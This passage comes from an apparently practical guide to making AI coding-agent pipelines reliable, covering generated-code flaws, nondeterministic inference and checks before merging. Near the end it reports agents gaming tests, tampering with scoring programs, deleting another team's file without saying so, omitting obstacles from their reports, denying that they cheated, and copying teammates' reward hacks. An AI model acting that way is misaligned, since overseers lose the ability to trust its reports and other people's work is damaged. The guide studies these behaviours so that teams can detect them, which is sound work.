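The share was 2.6% for human solutions to the same tasks. The gap shrank but remained after the researchers accounted for the models' programs failing more tests. Overflow was the most common violation in the generated code, at about 5 per 100 programs, compared with 0.7 per 100 for human-written programs. This supports the suspicion that many of the overflows Rust reports go unnoticed in C++.

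Mahmud and colleagues call the result a stable property of the models because the rates barely changed between rounds. The overall rate is stable, but that doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time, since model A's systematic errors and model B's random ones would both produce stable rates.

Comparing the three programs a model wrote for each task could show whether violations occur at random or depend on the task. Tests for the sanitizers were available for 560 tasks, and 15.5% of the generated programs that ran at least one test had a violation. All three of a model's programs would have violations on about 2 of the 560 tasks if violations occurred at random, and on about 87 if they depended only on the task. The researchers have released their results for every program, so anyone can count how many tasks there actually were.

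In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more directly. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write complete web applications, and used two automatic scanners to find likely flaws. They then scored how often a flaw associated with a feature, such as a login page, recurred under different conditions.

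| Where the same flaw might return | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Other applications with the same feature | 31% | 51% |
| The same request in other words | 12% | 36% |
| Applications of the same type, such as online shops | 28% | 46% |
| Applications of a different type | 42% | 59% |

The flaws returned too often to be isolated accidents. For every model, the score was higher across different types of application than within one type, which Kordonsky and colleagues take as evidence of general coding habits. But a habit unrelated to the type of application should produce equal scores, so part of the gap probably comes from how the scores work. The low scores for reworded requests suggest that many flaws depend on the wording or on chance. In a manual audit, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns.

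Both explanations hold for some flaws. A second attempt may remove a given flaw, but the pipeline's owners should also keep a list of flaws for each sensitive feature and check for them whenever the agent works on that feature.

Telling the model to be careful does much less. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an instruction to write secure code improved results by an average of 4 percentage points. When Mahmud and colleagues showed the models two clean human-written programs before each task, violations fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

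More capable models make fewer compile errors, but the security of their code has not improved as much. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Veracode found generated code was still vulnerable even though its syntax was nearly perfect. Veracode sells security testing and benefits from such findings, but the academic studies have similar results. A pipeline whose builds almost never fail may still produce the same insecure code every week.

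### Bugs in the training code

Models learn from public code, which contains many bugs. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) tested whether early models would repeat them. The researchers collected 16,899 single-statement mistakes in Java projects that programmers had later corrected. They gave each model the code leading up to each mistake and let it continue.

The largest version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote the old bug 4,452 times and the correct statement 2,267 times. In the remaining cases it wrote something else, which was usually wrong too. Codex assigned bugs and corrections about the same probability, so the probabilities were of little use for telling them apart. People had already made mistakes in all of these places, so the results are much worse than they would be for ordinary code.

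Adding a comment that described the next few lines helped, but less than the change in the ratio of bugs to correct statements suggests. Codex had written twice as many bugs as correct statements, and the comments brought the two counts close together, at 5,329 bugs and 5,149 correct statements. Both counts rose because Codex reproduced either the known bug or its known fix more often and wrote something else less often.

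*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to seven later models and 546 known bugs. On average, the models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original ones (83% for GPT-4o). In one case, the code needed a separate line for each of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but the original programmer used `p1` in both lines, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

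A model may produce an identical bug without having memorized it. Copying a line and forgetting to change one character is a natural mistake, and the model may have made it for the same reason the programmer did. The models were also given only the code before the bug, which sometimes may not have been enough to determine the correct code.

Missing precautions can spread the same way bugs do. *Broken by Default* notes that C code on the internet rarely checks for overflow when it calculates how much memory to request. The models in that study also left out the check, and telling them directly to add it had no measurable effect on those tasks. Yet the same models detected 70 of 89 problems when they reviewed their own code, so they could recognize most of the flaws but still followed the usual pattern when writing.

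### Names that sound right

Invented packages likely have another cause, because most of them never existed for a model to copy. Gooding reports that only 0.17% of the invented names in the 2024 data belonged to packages that PyPI had removed. Models seem to build new names from familiar parts. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answered one request with both real and invented packages. The model produced some of the right names but could not separate them from others that only sounded right.

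Naming conventions make some errors predictable. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules whose names look exactly like package names, but they come only as part of Ember's main package. All five of Churilov's models treated some of these modules as separate packages. Models also mix up languages. In the 2024 data, 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented belonged to real JavaScript packages.

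Models invent package names more often in some programming languages than in others. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a small DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 13% of its Python packages but 45% of its Rust packages. A team that uses several languages should therefore count invented names separately for each.

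### Requests that invite the error

Sometimes the request itself contains the mistake. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models for help with a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, and 16 of them answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. Raj and Sahu found a similar effect in a small Llama model that was given one retry. The model almost always ended up with acceptable package names on routine tasks such as data processing, but it failed up to 73% of the time on requests designed to provoke invented names. If a developer misremembers a package name in a request, rerunning the request will probably not correct it.

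An ambiguous request is a less obvious source of errors, but those errors can be just as persistent. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the bugs of three early models into ten patterns and found that misinterpretation of the request accounted for 21% of the buggy samples. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) likewise found that conflicts with the user's requirements were frequent, and that their number depended on both the prompt's quality and the model. If a request says "adults only" and the model interprets this as "over 18", every rerun may wrongly exclude 18-year-olds, and the code will look reasonable each time.

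The pipeline's owners can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. In their test of 200 tasks, three tasks failed all five runs and produced 15 of the 20 faults. Suppose they rewrite the first task's request to say "18 or over", and the task then passes all 20 new runs. The request was the cause, and a template that asks for exact limits may prevent similar faults. The second task still fails with a clearer request, but passes once they delete an old, faulty function that the agent had been copying from the same file. The third fails whatever they change, so they give tasks of that kind to a person. If both repairs last, the agent's fault rate on the 200 tasks falls from 2% to 1%, and giving the third task to a person lowers it to 0.5%.

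## Find out why identical requests give different code

In the invented test of 200 tasks, five tasks passed four of their five runs and failed one, although the agent received the same request each time. The difference could come from the random draw of tokens, from rounding in the model's arithmetic, or from a change in the hosted model, the harness, the repository or the tools. The pipeline's owners control some of these sources but can't see others.

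### Sampling

At any temperature above zero, the sampling routine picks tokens at random, so some variation is intentional. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, made the first systematic study of how this variation affects code. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and ran the five programs on the problem's tests. The table shows the share of problems where no test produced the same output from all five programs.

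| Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 contest problems) | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (500 problems of mixed difficulty) | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval (164 short functions) | 47.6% | 18.3% |

Requiring all five programs to agree is a strict standard. On HumanEval at temperature 1, pairs of programs gave the same output on 67% of tests on average. But for 40% of the problems, one program passed every test and another passed none.

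These results come from GPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much current code varies. But Bjarnason and colleagues also found in 2026 that temperature 0 reduces variation in coding agents without removing it. Lowering the temperature didn't make GPT-3.5's programs more correct either. On CodeContests, they passed an average of 16% of tests at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0.

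The remaining variation is puzzling, because at temperature 0 the routine always picks the most probable token. In another of the study's experiments, Ouyang and colleagues asked for five programs in a single request at temperature 0, and the programs were nearly always the same. Something other than the prompt must therefore have differed between separate requests.

### Rounding and batches

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 12.3 and four copies of 0.04:

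```
Large number first:   12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, which rounds to 12.3
                      three more additions of 0.04 also leave 12.3
                      total: 12.3

Small numbers first:  0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16
                      12.3 + 0.16 = 12.46, which rounds to 12.5
                      total: 12.5
```

If this total is the model's score for `>=`, and `>` has a score of 12.4, the model selects `>` with the first order and `>=` with the second. Real models keep more digits, so the order matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But a program can contain hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie can occur at any of them.

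Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time. On this evidence, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order changes because the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable sequence.

The cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The GPU can therefore get one result for a row of numbers on its own and another for the same row in a batch of 2,048. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. Batching would also explain the clue from 2023, since programs generated within one request probably shared a batch.

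### How one token changes the rest of a program

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

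Both versions are true, but a harmless difference can lead to a harmful one later, because the model computes each token from all the text before it. Here are two invented answers to a request for a function that counts people aged 18 or over:

```python
# Version 1
def count_adults(ages):
    return sum(age >= 18 for age in ages)

# Version 2
def count_adults(ages):
    total = 0
    for age in ages:
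        if age > 18:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The answers first differ at `return` and `total`, and either is a good way to start. But the model then has different text to continue in each version, and by the time it reaches the comparison in version 2, the wrong sign has become more probable than the right one. In a coding agent, the first difference might instead be a command that opens a different file, after which the two runs may have little in common.

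### Serving software that gives identical output

Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the kernels to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

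The new kernels were slower. On a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the best version of the new kernels took 42 seconds, about 62% longer.

Teams that run open-weight models on their own servers can now switch on a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program. In 50 trials with different batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same one. Requests in deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of the three attention kernels that SGLang supports, and 45% to 55% longer with the third.

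SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that determines the random draws. The same prompt and seed always give the same output, even at temperatures above 0, so a team can generate varied attempts and still reproduce any one of them. When the mode was released, it didn't work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or for models spread over more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

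*LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that both SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, included kernels of this kind, but that few teams used them outside debugging and verification. A single request that needs identical output forces its whole batch through these slower kernels, which cut the server's total output by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026), published in August, avoids most of the special kernels by padding batches to fixed shapes. This works because most standard kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch has the same shape.

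Besides the kernels, the way a server processes a prompt can make the output vary. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results for part of it in one run and recompute them in the next. These choices can change the output if they change what the kernels receive.

The owners of the invented pipeline could afford the slowdown. If they ran the model themselves and the $1 per change were all computing cost, 34% more time would add $340 a month and a 56% loss of output would add about $1,270, both small next to the $20,000 spent on review. Reproducible runs would help them investigate faults but would not reduce the number of faults.

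### Changes in the hosted model

Rounding makes output vary from one minute to the next. A change made by the company that hosts the model can shift the error rate for weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse. He said that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file, and that Anthropic saw nowhere for drift to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). Problems the following year showed that a lot can go wrong outside that file.

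InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's account of the three bugs. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and from Sonnet 4 for about eight. A compiler bug in the step that selects the most probable tokens affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs affected a small share of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and a growing share from August 29, until Anthropic fixed it on September 4.

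Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, and *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A pass rate for finished work can hide the same kind of decline in a pipeline. In the invented pipeline, the agent generates 3,000 versions of code each month, 150 of which normally contain an error, and 20 faulty changes remain after its repairs. The owners would be more likely to notice a decline by tracking errors in the generated versions than by tracking the faulty changes that remain.

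### Changes in the harness

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes to its harness in the spring of 2026.

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
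| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words | April 16 to 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a team that called the same models from its own harness would have seen no difference. A team that used Claude Code could have had a worse agent for most of seven weeks without changing anything. If the agent in the invented pipeline lost 3% of its successes, it would make about 50 faulty changes a month instead of 20.

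All three changes were hard to catch, and early complaints were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. The company had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found one only when it removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user's plausible explanation that a model told to be brief skips rereading its source material.

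### Changes in the repository and tools

Identical requests can lead to different prompts because the harness adds files and tool results to each request. In a pipeline that merges 1,000 changes a month, the code an agent reads in the afternoon may differ from the code it read that morning. Another developer may have renamed a function or added a faulty example that the agent could copy.

Tools can also return different results even when the repository hasn't changed. A package registry may offer a newer version, a web search may find other pages, and a test may time out because the machine is busy. Even a timestamp in a tool's output changes the prompt. Deterministic serving can't prevent these differences, since it guarantees the same output only for identical input.

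### Narrow down the source

If the owners save the full text of every query to the model, they can compare a successful run with a failed one and look for the first difference. If the first queries differ, the cause is in the harness, the repository or the tools, and the differing text usually shows which. If the first queries are identical but the answers differ, the cause is sampling or something on the server.

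To separate those two, the owners can send the saved query 20 times within an hour at temperature 0, if the model allows that setting. Any remaining variation probably comes from batching or from differences between servers. The owners can then compare the new answers with answers to the same query from a month earlier. If the answers within each group are similar but the two groups differ, the host has probably changed something.

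Comparing the runs this way shows where they first differ, which may not be where the error came from. In the example above, they first differ at `return` and `total`, but the error is in a comparison later in the code. Some harnesses also hide part of the prompt, so users can't rule out a change in the hidden part.

### Identical code can be wrong every time

Suppose a vague request for "adults only" leads the model to give `>` a probability of 51% and `>=` 49%. At temperature 1, about half of all runs exclude 18-year-olds. Setting the temperature to 0 on a deterministic server makes every run exclude them, which turns a random error into a systematic one.

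Making the output identical also removes a warning that a request is unclear. Two runs that treat 18-year-olds differently reveal the problem, whereas 20 identical programs can make an unclear request look clear. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a goal. Pipeline owners can avoid much of the conflict between variation and repeatability by using seeds, because they can test a task with 20 different seeds and still replay the run that failed.

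A deterministic agent can be as hard to predict on new tasks as a nondeterministic one. Rewording the request or adding a comment to a file changes the model's input, which may change the output completely.

### Pin, record, store and rerun

Pinning means requesting a fixed version rather than the newest one. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, a dated version of an OpenAI model. A team can also pin its harness, its packages and the agent's container. This prevents many accidental changes, but pinning the model name would not have prevented the bugs of 2025, which were in the servers. Pinning can also preserve a bug. A team that pinned Claude Code to a version from early April 2026 would have kept the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. Hosts eventually withdraw old models, so pinning only postpones some changes.

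Records of the settings should contain actual values. The entry "reasoning effort: default" would have looked the same before and after March 4, when the default dropped from high to medium. But users can't record the batch size or the state of a host's servers, and a record may not be enough to repeat an experiment. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, 2025). Only five were fit to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results.

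Stored outputs are more dependable because nobody has to generate them again. Once the pipeline has merged a change, users run that saved code, which stays the same however much the model varies afterward. The owners can also use saved prompts, tool results and rejected versions to investigate a fault months later, but they need new runs to find out how often the same request would have failed.

Of these precautions, only rerunning a fixed set of tasks after each change measures whether the agent has become worse. The owners should also rerun them on a schedule, since a host may not announce its changes. One round of the 200 invented tasks costs $200 in model fees. If the fault rate rose from 2% to 5%, a round would produce about ten failures instead of four.

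Smaller or intermittent problems are easy to miss. Suppose a server bug spoils one run in 200. It would add five faulty changes a month to a pipeline already at its limit of 20, but a round of 200 tasks would have a 37% chance of missing it. A bug that peaks for an hour, as the routing error did, may be over before the next scheduled round, so the owners also have to watch the live pipeline.

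## Check each change before it is merged

Rerunning a fixed set of tasks can show that an agent has become worse, but it doesn't stop faulty changes from reaching users. In the invented pipeline, the checks before the merge have to stop 18 of the 20 faulty changes that the agent makes each month.

### Run the cheapest checks first

This table shows which checks catch the three example errors in Python: a missing `import math`, a package that nobody has published, and `age > 18` where the rule is "18 or over". The costs are invented.

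| Check | Cost per change | Missing import | Invented package | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | under $0.01 | not in Python | not in Python | no |
| Type checker, static analysis | $0.01 | yes | yes, if it isn't installed | no |
| Existing tests | $0.10 | if a test calls the function | if a test loads the file | if a test tries age 18 |
| New tests | $1 | if a test calls the function | if a test loads the file | if the test's author understood the rule |
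| Review by a model | $1 | usually | sometimes | if the request states the rule |
| Review by a person | $20 | sometimes | sometimes | if the person knows the rule and reads closely |

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. In Java it would also reject the missing import and the invented package, but Python doesn't look up names until it runs the code, so all three examples compile. A type checker, which looks for incompatible kinds of value, can also report the undefined name `math` and the import of a package that isn't installed. It won't catch the voting-age check that wrongly excludes 18-year-olds, because `>` is as legal as `>=`.

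Even early models mostly made errors that a compiler accepts. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 557 wrong solutions to short Python problems by six models from 2022 and 2023, and most of them compiled and ran. For example, one GPT-3.5 program converted numbers to another base with a loop that ran only while the number was above zero, so it returned an empty string for 0. Compile errors have become rarer since then, so compilers probably catch a smaller share of errors now.

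Existing tests catch changes that break something the program already did. They rarely cover what a change adds, so somebody has to write new tests for the additions. A model can review the change against the request and detect that `>` contradicts "18 or over". A human reviewer costs 20 times as much but may know things that the request leaves out, such as the age at which customers count as adults under the company's contracts.

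The cheap checks come first mainly because the agent can run them so often. It generates 3,000 versions of code a month, and a static analyzer can examine all of them for $30, while human review of every version would cost $60,000. Jarmak recommends using the simplest check that can catch each kind of fault, which saves reviewers from looking for missing imports.

### Plant known faults to measure the catch rate

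The owners can't work out a catch rate from the faults they found, because they don't know how many they missed. Checking a random sample of changes by hand doesn't help much either. In Jarmak's example workload, 20 of every 1,000 items are defective, the same share as in the invented pipeline. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

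A better method is to put known faults into correct changes and count how many the checks catch. Suppose the owners plant 40 faults of each kind and get these invented results:

| Fault | Planted | Caught | Share of the agent's real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| Invented package | 40 | 40 | 25% |
| Wrong boundary | 40 | 13 | 15% |

The checks caught 93 of the 120 planted faults, or 78%. But the agent omits imports far more often than it gets boundaries wrong, so each kind has to count in proportion to its real share:

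```
catch rate = 0.60 × 40/40 + 0.25 × 40/40 + 0.15 × 13/40 = 0.90
```

This is still a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for wrong boundaries runs from 20% to 48%, or 1.6 to 2.4 escaped boundary faults a month. Even a check that caught all 40 missing imports in the test could miss 7% of them in use, or nearly one a month.

The owners should run every check on every planted fault, even those an earlier check has caught, to see which faults several checks miss. They should also run the checks on good changes to count false alarms.

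A program can plant faults quickly by replacing `>=` with `>`, but an agent's own mistakes may be harder to find. Undoing old fixes produces more realistic faults. A benchmark by Huryn contains 105 bugs in two working code bases of about 28,000 and 60,000 lines, most of them created by removing a past fix. The projects' own tests still pass with these bugs present, so the bugs are a good way to evaluate reviewers and new tests. A team that copies this method should again hide the later history, this time from any model that reviews the code.

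Human reviewers shouldn't know which changes contain planted faults or which week the test takes place, because knowing would make them read more closely than usual. The pipeline must block every change that contains a planted fault from merging, even if the reviewers approve it.

### When a second check adds nothing

Suppose the owners add a second check that also catches 90% of faults. The two together catch 99% only if the new check catches 90% of the faults that the old ones miss:

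```
share missed by both = share A misses × share of those that B also misses
                0.01 = 0.10 × 0.10
```

In the invented pipeline, the existing checks miss two wrong boundaries a month. A second check that catches 18 of the 20 faults could catch both of those, one of them, or neither.

| Faults that the second check misses | Escaped faults a month | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
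| Two at random | 0.2 | 99% |
| Two missing imports | 0 | 100% |
| The same two wrong boundaries | 2 | 90% |

A new check will often miss the faults that existing checks miss, because a fault that is hard for one check to find is usually hard for others too. The pipeline's owners should therefore measure how many of those missed faults the new check catches, since its overall catch rate is a poor guide to how much it will add.

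A check with a low overall catch rate can be far more useful than one with a higher rate if it catches the faults that would otherwise escape. Suppose a tool finds each changed comparison and runs the code with values just below, at and just above the limit. If it catches all three wrong boundaries and nothing else, its catch rate is 15%, but escaped faults fall from two a month to zero. The tool needs the correct answer for each value, which must come from a clear request or from a person.

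### Changes that pass their tests and still aren't good enough

Benchmarks for coding agents rely on tests much as a pipeline does, and audits have found serious flaws in those tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

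OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, so a high score could mean that a model had seen the answers in training. This is less of a concern in a private pipeline, but tests that are too strict would still reject correct code there, and an agent might respond by rewriting it.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In some of them, the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. This is the flaw that matters most for escaped faults. For 9.4% of all tasks, it was the problem human engineers named most often, while the review by OpenAI's agents put the figure at 4.1%. A team that asks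 a model to look for weak tests may therefore undercount them.

Even good tests can miss problems that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, would notice. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI agents had made to three open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human work. That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human changes that the projects had already merged.

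The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the tasks resemble the small changes in the invented pipeline. Some of the agents' changes were rejected for faults (they failed to solve the problem or broke other code), but others were rejected because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also could not respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

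More recent results come from *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers wrote problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted score.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
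| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

The score for Fable 5.2 is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the other scores are from Cognition. A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points, so the scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. They are also weak evidence of how often these models get a small, clearly described change right, because the tasks are large and leave the agent to work out many requirements.

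The criteria are still useful as a list of what to look for. Some cover what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one part of the code also fixes it in similar parts. For example, an agent might correct `age > 18` in the voting function but leave it in the registration form. Every test of the voting function would pass, but searching the code for the same comparison would find the second copy within seconds.

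### Tests and reviews that repeat the author's mistake

If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may put the same mistake in both:

```python
def may_vote(age):
    return age > 18

def test_may_vote():
    assert may_vote(30)
    assert not may_vote(18)    # wrong: the rule is "18 or over"
```

This test passes, and it will fail as soon as somebody corrects the function. Planting faults in the code doesn't reveal the problem either. If a tool replaces `>` with `>=`, the test fails and the tool counts it as a strong test, even though the replacement corrected the code.

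The expected answers in the tests have to come from somewhere other than the code. A separate model can write the tests from the request alone, before the agent starts work. If the request is worded "18 or over", the tests have a good chance of being right. If the wording is just "adults only", the separate model may misread it the same way the agent does, so a person should supply the expected answer for age 18.

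A new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both may help confirm that nothing else broke, but it isn't evidence that the agent made the requested change.

Reviewers can share the author's mistakes in the same way. Models can find many of the security flaws in their own code, but they have more trouble with subtle bugs. Salesforce's benchmark *VIBEPASS* found that leading models did much worse at finding and repairing these bugs than at writing code, where they often score above 90% on standard benchmarks. A wrong boundary, for example, looks fine to a reviewer who reads the request the way the author did.

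Models may also favor their own output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that six recent models preferred their own output to better human output when the research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own work. Those tasks were not small code changes, so the preference may be weaker in a pipeline where many questions are answered by running tests. The finding is still a good reason not to let the agent's model decide whether to merge its own version or a developer's correction.

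Using another company's model as the reviewer helps only where it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. The two sometimes make the same ones, as the shared package names showed. The owners can test for this by giving the reviewer real past mistakes from the model that wrote the code, along with planted ones.

How often the reviewer agrees with a person is a poor measure of how well it catches errors. In one of Jarmak's examples, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items. Both accept 85 and both reject 5, and each also rejects 5 that the other accepts. If one grader is a person who is always right, the other has caught only 5 of the 10 bad items. Two graders who accept everything would always agree but wouldn't catch any bad items.

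### Work that only looks finished

Agents nearly always submit work, whether or not they have solved the task. Jarmak describes a test of four models in which one model submitted work in every attempt but solved the task in only 44% of them.

Some of this work passes because the agent cheated. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

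| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates depend on the scenarios that Gray Swan chose and won't apply directly to small code changes. But the rates differ so much between models that a team should consider them when it picks one.

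A model that rarely cheats may still fail to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two alignment tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

Suppose the invented pipeline's agent has to load prices from `rates.csv` and can't find the file. It writes a function that returns an empty list when the file is missing, and reports that the task is complete. The code compiles, and the tests pass because they never check whether the list contains any prices. But the harness recorded the failed attempt to open the file, so a simple rule can hold back any change whose final message omits a command that failed. Similar rules can flag changes that delete or loosen tests.

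Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. NIST, the US standards agency, instead searched transcripts of agents' runs for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported, but it warns that its search tool may have missed others.

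Agents also cheat more when they see other agents do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The pipeline's owners should therefore hide some tests from the agents and remove rejected cheats from any files or notes that other agents read.

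### Use people where a missed fault costs most

Human reviewers make mistakes too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove flawed ones. The later audit examined only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and still found serious flaws in about 82 of them.

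Faults are also rare by the time a change reaches a human reviewer. In the hypothetical pipeline, the automatic checks catch all 17 missing imports and invented packages, which leaves three wrong boundaries among 983 changes. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.7% of the time, so planting faults is a good way to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention.

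Reviewers have less time for each change as the number of changes grows. Reviewing 1,000 changes a month at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours. If the agent made 5,000 changes a month and the company hired nobody, reviewers would have 2.4 minutes for each. Spending 12 minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about six people.

The owners can estimate what a review is worth and compare that with its cost:

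```
value of a review = chance that the change is still faulty
                    × share of those faults that the reviewer catches
                    × cost of an escaped fault
```

The average change has a 0.3% chance of containing a fault. A reviewer catches one fault in three, and a merged fault costs $3,000, so a review saves about $3 on average and costs $20. If a merged fault would cost $200,000, the same review would save about $200.

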